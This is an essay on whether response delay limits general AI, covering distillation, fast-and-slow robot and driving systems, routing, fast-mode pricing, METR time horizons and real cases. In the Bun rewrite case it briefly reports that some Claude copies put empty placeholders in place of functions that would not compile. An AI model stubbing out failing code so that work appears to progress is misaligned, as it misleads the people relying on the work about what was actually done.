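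A distilled model can sometimes handle unfamiliar material. Yu and colleagues' distilled judge learned from one collection of questions and then agreed with human experts 72% of the time on another, close to GPT-4's 74% with written reasoning. It trailed GPT-4 mostly in reasoning, coding and extracting information, where a judge has to work through the answer to check it. A distilled model can apply a pattern it has learned to new examples, but it has more trouble with problems that need a new sequence of steps.

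Greenblatt's results show that larger students can do more steps at once. Depth, however, seems to help only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small chess network while keeping its total size the same. With 8 layers it solved 80% of a set of puzzles, with 16 it solved 81%, and with 32 it solved 80%. If the serial scaling hypothesis is right, there are problems that no amount of distillation will let a model answer in one pass.

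Distillation also takes work up front for each new task, and the amount varies enormously. The last-letters task needed 200 training questions, while the chess network needed 24 years of processor time. The judging task lies in between. Yu and colleagues started with 19,672 pairs of answers and judged each pair twice, using about 2,118 tokens per judgement, or 83 million in total. The student saves about 2,114 tokens per judgement, so it makes up for those tokens after roughly 39,000 judgements, plus some more to offset the training itself. A company that rates millions of answers would gain almost immediately, but one that rates a few hundred would be better off with the slow method.

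The developer also has to know about the task in advance, a weakness distillation shares with the scripts GPT-6 Astra wrote for its games. But unlike a script, a distilled network can learn tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as judging which of two essays people will prefer.

### Whether the result is still general

Whether a student remains general depends on what it copied. DeepSeek's students learned from reasoning on many subjects and could still reason about new questions, so they remained general, though weaker than R1. The chess network is a specialised system trained on data labelled by a slow one, and it can only play chess. Yu and colleagues' students are closer to the chess network, since each learned to do one kind of task quickly. Training a model heavily on one task can also make it worse at others, and Yu and colleagues didn't report how their students did on other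 tasks.

The same model can keep both modes. Li Auto's mixed model could decide immediately or reason first, depending on the prompt, and in each mode it scored less than half a point below a model trained for that mode alone. Yu and colleagues suggest repeating the distillation, so that a model distils the tasks it has mastered and saves slow reasoning for those it can't yet do well.

Distillation therefore weakens the second and fifth premises of the argument from speed. The second was that training can't shorten the delay without giving up breadth or quality. That is false for judging answers and ignoring misleading opinions, and it was false for Frogger and Snake, but it still holds for problems with many dependent steps. Distillation supports the fourth premise, that people can build good enough specialised systems at a tolerable cost, because a general system can produce the training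 examples. But this also counts against the fifth premise, since the slow general system is then used to build the fast systems it competes with.

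## Can one system react fast and still reason slowly?

Distillation moves slow thinking into training, so it only helps with tasks the developer foresaw. A two-speed system can still think slowly during a task, because it has a fast part that acts and a slower part that reasons and guides it. Similarly, a waiter can keep a full tray level while working out which table ordered the soup.

### What the slow part passes on

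*Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a clear example from 2025 in which two networks control a robot's upper body. The slow one is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup" into one list of numbers. The fast network has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest list with newer camera images and joint positions, and sends commands to the arms, hands and head 200 times a second. It never waits for the slow network, so it sends about 25 commands for every new list.

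Running the large network 200 times a second would mean reading 1.4 trillion parameters a second, or 1.4 terabytes at one byte each. The low-power chips that fit inside a robot can't read memory nearly that fast. The small network needs to read only 16 gigabytes a second.

The slow network's output is always somewhat out of date. At eight updates a second, each list is based on an image that is 125 milliseconds old when the list arrives and 250 milliseconds old when the next list replaces it. Figure builds the same delay into training, so the fast network learns to use output of that age. A quarter of a second rarely changes which object the robot should pick up. It may well change where the object is, but the fast network can detect that from its own visual input.

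The slower the slow part of the system is, the longer its advice has to stay valid. Suppose it takes 3 seconds to respond, like GPT-6 Astra at low effort. If the right advice changes once a minute, the robot follows outdated advice 5% of the time. If it changes every 3 seconds, all the advice is outdated by the time it arrives. The slow part should therefore set goals and leave positions and forces to the fast part.

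### Robots in 2026

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network, which has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second to keep the whole body balanced. This network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Like the layers in Brooks's robots, the lower networks keep running whatever the higher ones are doing, but Helix's layers are learned and the top one processes language. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

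NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also paired a vision-language model with a fast network that generates movements. Its successor, GR00T 2, came out in November 2026 and predicts both the robot's next movements and what the camera will see as a result. The planner is now a separate model. According to Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), AI agents can call GR00T 2 to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) reports that with a reasoning model planning and checking, the robot successfully assembled each of three kinds of toy 97 or 98 times out of 100.

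Google has made a similar division. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a family of models that includes one for moving the robot, one for reasoning about its surroundings, and a version of the movement model that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* lists screwing in a light bulb and tying knots among the movements the system can make.

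| System | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | 7 to 9 updates a second | 200 commands a second |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Sets goals, such as carrying bowls to a counter | 200 commands a second, plus balance at 1,000 |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 10 updates a second | 120 commands a second |
| Gemini Robotics, first version (2025) | About 0.25 seconds from camera image to new actions | 50 commands a second |
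| GR00T 2 Turbo (2026) | Separate reasoning model plans and checks | 0.124 seconds per prediction |

A general model can also control a robot directly. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a test of robot manipulation, but Huxiu reports that it took 18.56 seconds per decision, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. The robot would spend 19 minutes waiting if Astra decided each of the 61 actions in the dishwasher task. Having Astra plan the job once and leave the movements to a fast network would add 8% to the four-minute task.

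Fast reactions don't guarantee that the robot does the job well. For Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes that the robot had never seen and had it tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56% with the network's design unchanged, but the robot still failed nearly half the time.

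### Moving while the next movements are computed

Even the fast part of a robot may be too slow to compute each movement separately. Many robot models therefore predict a series of movements at once, called an action chunk. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a model whose chunks contain 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, or one second in total. Normally the robot carries out 25 of them, stops, and computes a new chunk from what it now sees. Computing takes 76 milliseconds and the network connection adds 10 to 20, so the robot moves for half a second and then stops for about 90 milliseconds. If the delay grew by 200 milliseconds, the robot would stand still 37% of the time.

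One remedy is to start computing the next chunk before the current one runs out, but the two chunks may call for incompatible movements. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two may send it into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, treats this like filling in the missing part of a picture:

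1. The robot estimates how many movements it will make before the new chunk is ready. If the delay is 320 milliseconds, that is 16 movements.
2. It will certainly carry out the next 16 movements of the old chunk, so the method fixes them as the start of the new one.
3. The model fills in the rest from the latest camera image. It stays close to the old plan at first, and the old plan's influence fades further ahead.
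4. The final movements, which lie beyond the end of the old chunk, are free of it.

Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials across all the methods. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't slow real-time chunking, while the stop-and-go method got steadily slower. Averaging the chunks shook the arms so hard at those delays that it triggered the robot's safety stop. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner even with the pauses excluded, which suggests that smoother movement led to fewer mistakes.

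The method increases computation time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this increase by training the model beforehand to cope with the delay.

Real-time chunking hides the delay but doesn't make the robot react sooner. With a 320-millisecond delay, new camera images can't change the arm's movement for at least 320 milliseconds, by which time a dropped cup has fallen half a metre. The delay also can't exceed half the length of a chunk, which makes the limit 500 milliseconds here. A model that took 18.56 seconds to respond would have to predict 37 seconds of movement in advance, which is impractical in a kitchen with people in it.

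### Cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described a two-speed design in December 2025. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, while a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the fast network may detect enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should change lanes or turn round. Both feed a common component that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. The cars can also request advice from a person in a remote centre, and they stay in control while they wait.

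NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, keeps its reasoning short enough to fit into the driving loop. The model writes a brief account of what it will do and why, then plans a path, and the whole process takes 99 milliseconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres in that time. In difficult situations, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path. In production cars, NVIDIA also runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the learned one.

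Both sides can cite Waymo's record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, up to June, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Critics can fairly count this as a success for specialisation, since the system only drives. It is also the largest body of evidence that a machine can meet tight deadlines while using a slower model for unusual scenes, though it doesn't show how much the slower model contributes.

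The failures happened in unusual situations. According to the same report, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways that month after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

These cases look more like failures of understanding than of speed. If a closure is visible from 200 metres away, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has about 7 seconds before reaching it, more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra needs at low effort. A car behind a police patrol probably has longer. A system that reasoned well could have finished in time, so these failures suggest that the slow part needs to reason better, and are weak evidence that general reasoning is too slow for driving.

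### Two language models playing one game

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games for comparing designs for language models under time pressure. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, the apples disappear after a while. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner that doesn't explain its actions. Each game advances after a fixed number of tokens, and a player that hasn't chosen an action by then keeps going in the same direction or stands idle.

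Their own design, AgileThinker, runs two language models side by side. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 plans without interruption while the game continues. Towards the end of each step, DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length, reads the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. In one game of Snake, V3 running alone went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. R1 running alone identified the trap but was still analyzing a position two steps old. In AgileThinker, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap and headed for a safer apple.

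AgileThinker's score dropped much less than that of either model alone when conditions got harder. From the easiest games to the hardest, V3's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. When the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, R1's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The next table shows the scores from when Wen and colleagues used a real clock.

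| Game | AgileThinker | R1 alone | V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On that clock, however, each step of the game lasted six minutes. The "fast" model did best with about 2,000 tokens per move in Snake and Overcooked and 5,000 in Freeway, which took a minute and a half to four minutes at DeepSeek's speed of 0.047 seconds per token. On a service that writes 1,000 tokens a second, the same steps could last about 8 seconds, which is still too slow for dodging a car.

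Pairing two models also doesn't replace the need to train them under time pressure. Schneider and colleagues tested an AgileThinker built from a small model that had trained with the games paused. It earned an average of 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for the same small model trained in games that kept running.

### Thinking while the other person talks

In conversation, a slow model can reason while the user is still speaking or typing. People typically leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns, and rarely more than four seconds, but they take far longer to say or type what they want.

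*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) combines fast reactions with slow reasoning using an unmodified language model and about 200 lines of extra code. Each time the speech recogniser delivers a few more words, the program interrupts the model's reasoning, adds the new words to the model's text, which still contains its earlier reasoning, and lets it continue. In one exchange, a user asked about the weather in Denver and kept talking. The system looked up the forecast as soon as it heard "Denver" and began answering 3 seconds before the user had finished, an interruption some users might not welcome.

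Over 20 live test conversations, the average wait fell by 19%. It fell by 49% when the key word came early, and by 15% when the question only became clear at the end. In simulated speech, a model with 1.7 billion parameters finished thinking before the user stopped talking on 88% of school mathematics problems, and a model with 4 billion parameters did so on 52%. In a separate pilot on ten problems, giving a short reply immediately while reasoning continued in the background cut the time to the first words by about two-thirds, although those words might not contain the answer.

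Whether thinking during the conversation improves the answers is less clear. A language model acting as judge rated replies produced with thinking higher, but a different judge rated those without it higher. Li and Shi then checked what the systems said against lists of factual requirements. Models trained to score well with the judge met fewer requirements when they thought, because they left some of their conclusions unspoken. Training on answers that a program could check worked better, raising the share of listening tasks completed from 48% to 73%.

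*Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model reason while a person types. The model guesses several replies the person might send and reasons about each in advance. When the real reply arrives, the program picks the closest guess and uses a form of speculative decoding to keep as much of the prepared reasoning as still fits. The model then continues from there. Unlike Schoppers's universal plans, this method prepares for only a few likely situations and can still reason if the guess is wrong.

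The table shows accuracy and average wait for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in three simulated conversations.

| Conversation | Answering at once | Thinking after the reply | Thinking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 78.3%, 0.15 s | 81.1%, 2.15 s | 82.7%, 1.03 s |
| Diagnosing a patient | 35.5%, 0.22 s | 46.7%, 2.56 s | 47.4%, 1.43 s |
| Clarifying a vague request | 76.4%, 0.25 s | 83.0%, 3.04 s | 83.7%, 2.32 s |

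Thinking ahead maintained accuracy and cut the wait by 52% in Twenty Questions, where the other player says only yes or no. It cut the wait by 44% with patients, who can say many things, and by 24% with vague requests, where the reply is hardest to guess. Wang and colleagues assumed people type about one token a second. People speak about three times as fast, so a voice assistant would have less time to prepare. Even the shortest of these waits is five times the usual gap between speakers.

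### Sending easy questions to a fast model

A service can also route each question to one model, sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slow model, so a user who asks for the capital of France doesn't wait a minute for the answer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found in *Fail Fast, or Ask* that the time saved is easy to overestimate, using 500 mathematics questions of the highest difficulty grade in a standard collection.

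Llama 3.1 405B, a model without extended reasoning, attempted every question and estimated the chance that its answer was right. If it was confident, the system used its answer. If it was unsure, the question went to a reasoning model. If it was very unsure, the question went straight to a human expert, whom the experiment treated as instant and always right. One would expect

average time = fast model's time + share passed on × slow model's average time

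Llama took 12.4 seconds per question and DeepSeek R1 took 89.7. If every question went to Llama first and half went on to R1, the average should have been 12.4 + 0.5 × 89.7, or about 57 seconds, 36% less than using R1 alone. The measured saving was 26%.

The formula fails because the slow model no longer gets an average set of questions. Suppose it needs 40 seconds for each of five easy questions and 140 for each of five hard ones, an average of 90. Now a fast model tries every question first, taking 10 seconds each, and passes on only the hard ones. The formula predicts an average of 10 + 0.5 × 90, or 55 seconds, a saving of 39%. The true average is 10 + 0.5 × 140, or 80 seconds, a saving of only 11%, because the slow model still handles all the hard questions.

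Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Sending the hardest questions to the expert reduces the drag, because those questions would have taken longest, but doesn't eliminate it. The last column below gives the time the slow model must have spent on the questions it received, calculated from the measured savings.

| Slow model | Average on all questions | Expected saving | Measured saving | Average on questions passed on |
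|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 90 s | 36% | 26% | 108 s |
| Qwen3 235B | 126 s | 40% | 28% | 156 s |
| OpenAI o3 | 68 s | 32% | 13% | 92 s |

Keeping three-quarters of the questions away from R1 raised the saving to 55%. But average accuracy on questions that the expert didn't handle fell from 96% to 85%, since Llama alone got 31% of them wrong.

Routing shortens the average wait, which helps when processing a million database records. It doesn't help with a hard question that has a deadline, because the person asking waits for both models in turn, 12 seconds longer than if the service had no router. A service could start both models together and stop the slow one when the fast one is confident, but it would then spend compute on some slow reasoning for every question.

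### Does the fast part win the argument for the critics?

A critic could accept all these results and still claim to have been right. In Helix, the network that moves the fingers has only 80 million parameters and reacts without deliberating, while the large general model does not move the robot directly. On this view, fast specialised systems carry out the tasks, as Szabo and others predicted, and general AI is an expensive way to supervise them.

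The usual reply is that generality belongs to the whole system, as it does in people. A spinal reflex pulls a person's hand back from a hot stove before they feel any pain, and a good typist doesn't consciously choose each finger. We still consider people generally intelligent because the same person can decide to type a poem or a tax return, or stop typing to put out a fire.

A reactive system can also cover a wide range of tasks, although the critics equate "reactive" with "specialised". AgileThinker's fast part is DeepSeek V3, a general language model, and Helix's fast network handles thousands of household objects that were not in its training data. Both react quickly because they do little reasoning per action.

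The comparison with people is weaker for learning. A person acquires new fast skills by practising, while a robot's fast part usually depends on engineers to collect data and retrain it. A planner that can describe how to tie a surgical knot is little use if the robot's hands can't tie it. GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on new tasks with no demonstrations, 71% with one and 95% with five. The gap with people is starting to narrow. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own fast scripts for video games, and Docca reports that the company MicroAGI automates building the simulated environments in which GR00T 2 practises swapping network cables.

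Whether the slow part is worth including depends on the job. If a robot plugs in the same cable all day, a firm can train the fast part once and do without the planner, so the critics are right in that case. In an unfamiliar home, with a different mess every day, the fast part needs something to choose its next task. In the games, the value of each part also depended on the conditions. AgileThinker did far better than V3 alone when the games were hard, and far better than R1 alone when time was short.

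Premise 5 of the argument from speed, that a general system can't get around its delay by directing fast ones, therefore fails for most of these systems. It still holds when a situation is new to the fast part and ends before the slow part has finished. Even then, a crude reaction is often enough. A car can brake for a sofa, a ladder or a cow before identifying it. A surgical robot can't rely on stopping if an artery starts to bleed, because that may be the worst thing it could do.

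## How much useful work needs a fast answer?

Premise 3 of the argument from speed is that a slower system loses to a faster one in a large share of valuable work, even if its answers are better. That share depends on how much work needs an answer in under a second, how much keeps a person waiting, and how much can run unattended. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate.

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, rates how often a job involves strict deadlines and how much it depends on reaction time, but neither rating gives the share of working hours that need a response within a second. An accountant's strict deadline may be three weeks away, and O*NET uses "reaction time" to mean how quickly someone moves a hand or foot in response to a signal.

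Research on remote work gives a rough, indirect estimate of how much work needs a fast answer. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Someone who works from home rarely has to control a machine or catch a falling object, so over a third of jobs probably include few tasks that need a response in under a second, apart from live conversation. The other jobs mix fast and slow tasks. A nurse may have to steady a patient who slips, but also spends part of the shift writing notes.

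AI companies' usage reports can't settle the question either. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its API as automation, in which the customer hands over a task, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. But these figures leave out the tasks critics have in mind, because customers don't bring a model work that it is too slow to do.

### Deadlines of under a second

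Machines took over the work with the tightest deadlines long ago. When lightning strikes a transmission line, a protective relay has to detect the short circuit and signal a breaker to open, usually within a few hundredths of a second. GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort would take about 3 seconds to answer, or 150 cycles of a 50-hertz grid. The relay is fast because it only compares currents and voltages with preset limits, which engineers can take days to choose. Similarly, trading firms use circuits and short programs to send orders, while people spend weeks devising the strategy.

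A general model can't replace the relay or the trading circuit, and critics are right that specialised systems are better at those tasks. But people don't do those tasks, and the engineer's and the strategist's jobs don't have sub-second deadlines. The specialised systems' advantage is therefore weak evidence of how much human work a slow general system could take over.

The best public evidence that general models can design fast systems comes from motor control. In 2023 Nvidia researchers built Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. These short programs score each attempt during training, and engineers often need many tries to get one right. GPT-4 wrote several, read the training results and revised them. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and the finished controllers ran without GPT-4. General models also supervise some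 robots by choosing which skill to run next. There is little comparable public evidence for grid protection and trading, because utilities change protection settings cautiously and trading firms keep their methods secret.

Most human work that still requires responses in under a second is physical, such as driving, cooking, building and caring for people, and it employs a lot of people. If general systems can't direct fast controllers well enough to do this work, premise 3 holds for a large part of the economy, though mostly outside offices.

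### What people do when they have to wait

The largest test of how long people will wait for a better answer took place on ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share among $20-a-month Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%.

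Four months later OpenAI switched the router off for free users and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Free users can still pick a reasoning model by hand, and Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

This is decent evidence that many people prefer a quick answer to a better one, at least for the questions they ask a free chatbot. It is weaker evidence about work, because a count of daily users gives the same weight to someone checking a recipe and someone checking a contract. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more to provide, so the company had a second motive for switching the router off for free users. And the tiny share of users who chose reasoning themselves doesn't show that the rest weighed the delay against the quality, because, as The Decoder points out, most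 users don't know that there are different models to choose from.

### The price of a saved minute

Prices show how much some customers will pay to avoid waiting. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price ($150 per million output tokens instead of $25) for up to 2.5 times the speed. Xiaomi's fast model cost three times as much and ran at about ten times the speed.

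Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second at the normal price of $25 per million tokens. A 3,000-token answer takes 60 seconds and costs 7.5 cents in normal mode. On Anthropic's terms, fast mode takes 24 seconds and costs 45 cents, so the user pays an extra 37.5 cents to save 36 seconds, or about 63 cents per minute saved. This rate is the same for answers of any length, because the extra cost and the time saved both grow in proportion to length.

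Agents are different because they read much more than they write. In the coding session used earlier to calculate hourly costs, the model rereads a history of about 140,000 tokens each round and writes only 500. At Opus 4.6's normal prices, with stored input at a tenth of the price of new input, a round costs about 9 cents. Fast mode makes the whole round six times as expensive but shortens only the writing time, from 10 seconds to 4.

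| Terms | Saved minute, single answer | Saved minute, coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times the price, 2.5 times the speed (Anthropic) | 63 cents | $4.44 |
| 3 times the price, 10 times the speed (Xiaomi's terms at Opus 4.6's prices) | 17 cents | $1.18 |

If someone earns $60 an hour, a minute of their time is worth $1. If they wait while the model works, the fast mode is worth buying for single answers under either set of terms, but it isn't worth buying for the agent under either one. If they work on something else in the meantime, even 17 cents may be too much.

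OpenAI and Anthropic have long charged half price for requests that can take up to 24 hours. For the single answer above, a customer who turns down the discount pays about 4 cents more to get it in a minute instead of some time in the next day.

### Time horizons and running times

For unattended work, a model must first be able to finish the job at all. METR measures this ability with time horizons. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% success rate.

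In November 2026 METR published results on new tasks, many of them much longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that a skilled person would work for 27 hours, though many readers think it means the model would. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's designers described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace half the time. The model's own running time is usually much shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete. This is largely because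 agents take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, whereas a person writes a bit, tests it and looks things up.

METR doesn't publish exact running times, because they vary too much with the provider and the set-up. If "several times" means five, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours, while a person working eight hours a day would need about three and a half days. So in the kind of work METR has measured, general AI is already faster than people when it succeeds, even with the time it spends reasoning.

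### Reliability matters more than speed

However, a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to check its work. Suppose a job would take a person 10 hours. An agent tries it first, then the person spends an hour checking the result and does the whole job if the agent has failed. The table gives the averages.

| Agent's speed | Success rate | Hours until the job is done | Hours the person works |
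|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a person's | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 50 times a person's | 50% | 6.2 | 6 |
| 5 times a person's | 90% | 4 | 2 |
| Same as a person's | 90% | 12 | 2 |

Making the agent ten times faster saves 1.8 hours, while raising its success rate to 90% saves four hours. The agent in the last row is as slow as a person and delays the job by two hours, but it frees the person for eight of the ten hours. A firm with many such jobs and no urgent deadline would benefit from it.

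The success rate on real work may be much lower than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that for the same models, at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons work out to roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a company's projects depend on earlier decisions and on other people.

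If Naam is right, response time matters more than we would infer from the 27-hour figure. An agent five times faster than a person finishes a 12-minute task in 2.4 minutes. That is too short for the person to start on anything else, so somebody would in practice be waiting during much of the work that seems, from benchmark results, able to run unattended.

Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It isn't clear that more time would have helped, because the models had no tight deadline.

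Another METR measure compares what agents and people achieve for the same money, counting the cost of running the AI, computing time for experiments and human labour. Its first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. According to The Decoder, METR had found in earlier tests that agents often finish simple, cheap tasks sooner than people but fall behind as the budget grows and the task gets harder. Working faster helps little once an agent has run out of good ideas.

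### A year's work in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had plagued it. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, tells it, a small team would have needed a full year, and Claude took 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the estimate of a year is his own.)

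That is 33 times faster by the calendar, but a large part of the gain came from running up to 64 copies of Claude at once, day and night. If all 64 had run throughout, they would have used 16,900 hours, while a team of four engineers works about 8,000 hours in a year. The copies weren't all busy the whole time, so their true total is lower, but it could well be as high as the team's. A firm could get the gain from running many copies day and night even if the model were no faster than a person.

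Writing code did not take up most of the 11 days either. The project added almost 800,000 lines on the first day, according to its log, but none of the new code worked at first. Much of the remaining time went on fixing about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and then getting Bun's tests to pass. Some of those tests take more than a minute each, and a misconfigured disk repeatedly froze the machine for minutes at a time. A model that generated tokens ten times faster would still have had to wait for the tests and the disk.

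The job was only partly unattended. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and then watched the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's files. Later, some put empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Sumner changed the instructions each time. The translation was also unusually easy to verify, because Bun's existing tests make about a million checks and don't depend on the language that Bun is written in.

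### A cipher that nobody had time for

The second case is much smaller: a coded letter written to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809 about the positions of French and allied troops, which later sat unread in an online archive. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, had GPT-6 Astra decipher it in six hours. Without digital tools, the task could have taken weeks. If that means three 40-hour weeks, the model was 20 times faster.

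Church then spent some evenings checking the solution and sent it for verification to Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers. The checking may therefore have taken about as long as the deciphering. Church would hardly have had a verified result any sooner with a version of Astra that took six minutes.

Comparing the model with a person also understates what the model added. Church explained that historians can solve ciphers like this one but "have more important problems to solve", so without the model's six-hour answer there would realistically have been no answer. Many other jobs probably go undone because they are worth doing only if they take almost none of a person's time, like reading every old contract in a filing cabinet or testing every page of a website. Critics who compare general AI's speed with a person's should also count the work that nobody would otherwise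 do.

### What forecasts should assume

Slow responses would spread the effects of AGI over time, although forecasts often give a single date, as if the effects would all arrive at once. A system that takes minutes to think could do unattended desk work long before it could serve customers by phone or look after a child. Employment forecasts for drivers and cooks should therefore allow extra time for fast controllers to become good enough, but there is much less reason to do this for programmers.

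Speed can also bring effects forward. This matters most in AI research, because better models can help build the next ones. METR studied this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so a year's progress takes about seven months. They now expect that an AI system able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

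The evidence behind this forecast is hard to examine. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Amdahl's law applies here too. If training runs and experiments take up half of a research project's calendar time, even instant thinking would only double the pace.

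The time-horizon trend also shows how much the disagreements matter. METR's January note still forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it around September 2027.

Measurement errors barely change this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date by about four months.

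The gap Naam describes matters more. If horizons on real projects are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grow equally fast, real projects lag by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the lag is getting longer. Faster chips would do little to shorten it, because the horizon depends on whether the agent succeeds, not on how long it takes.
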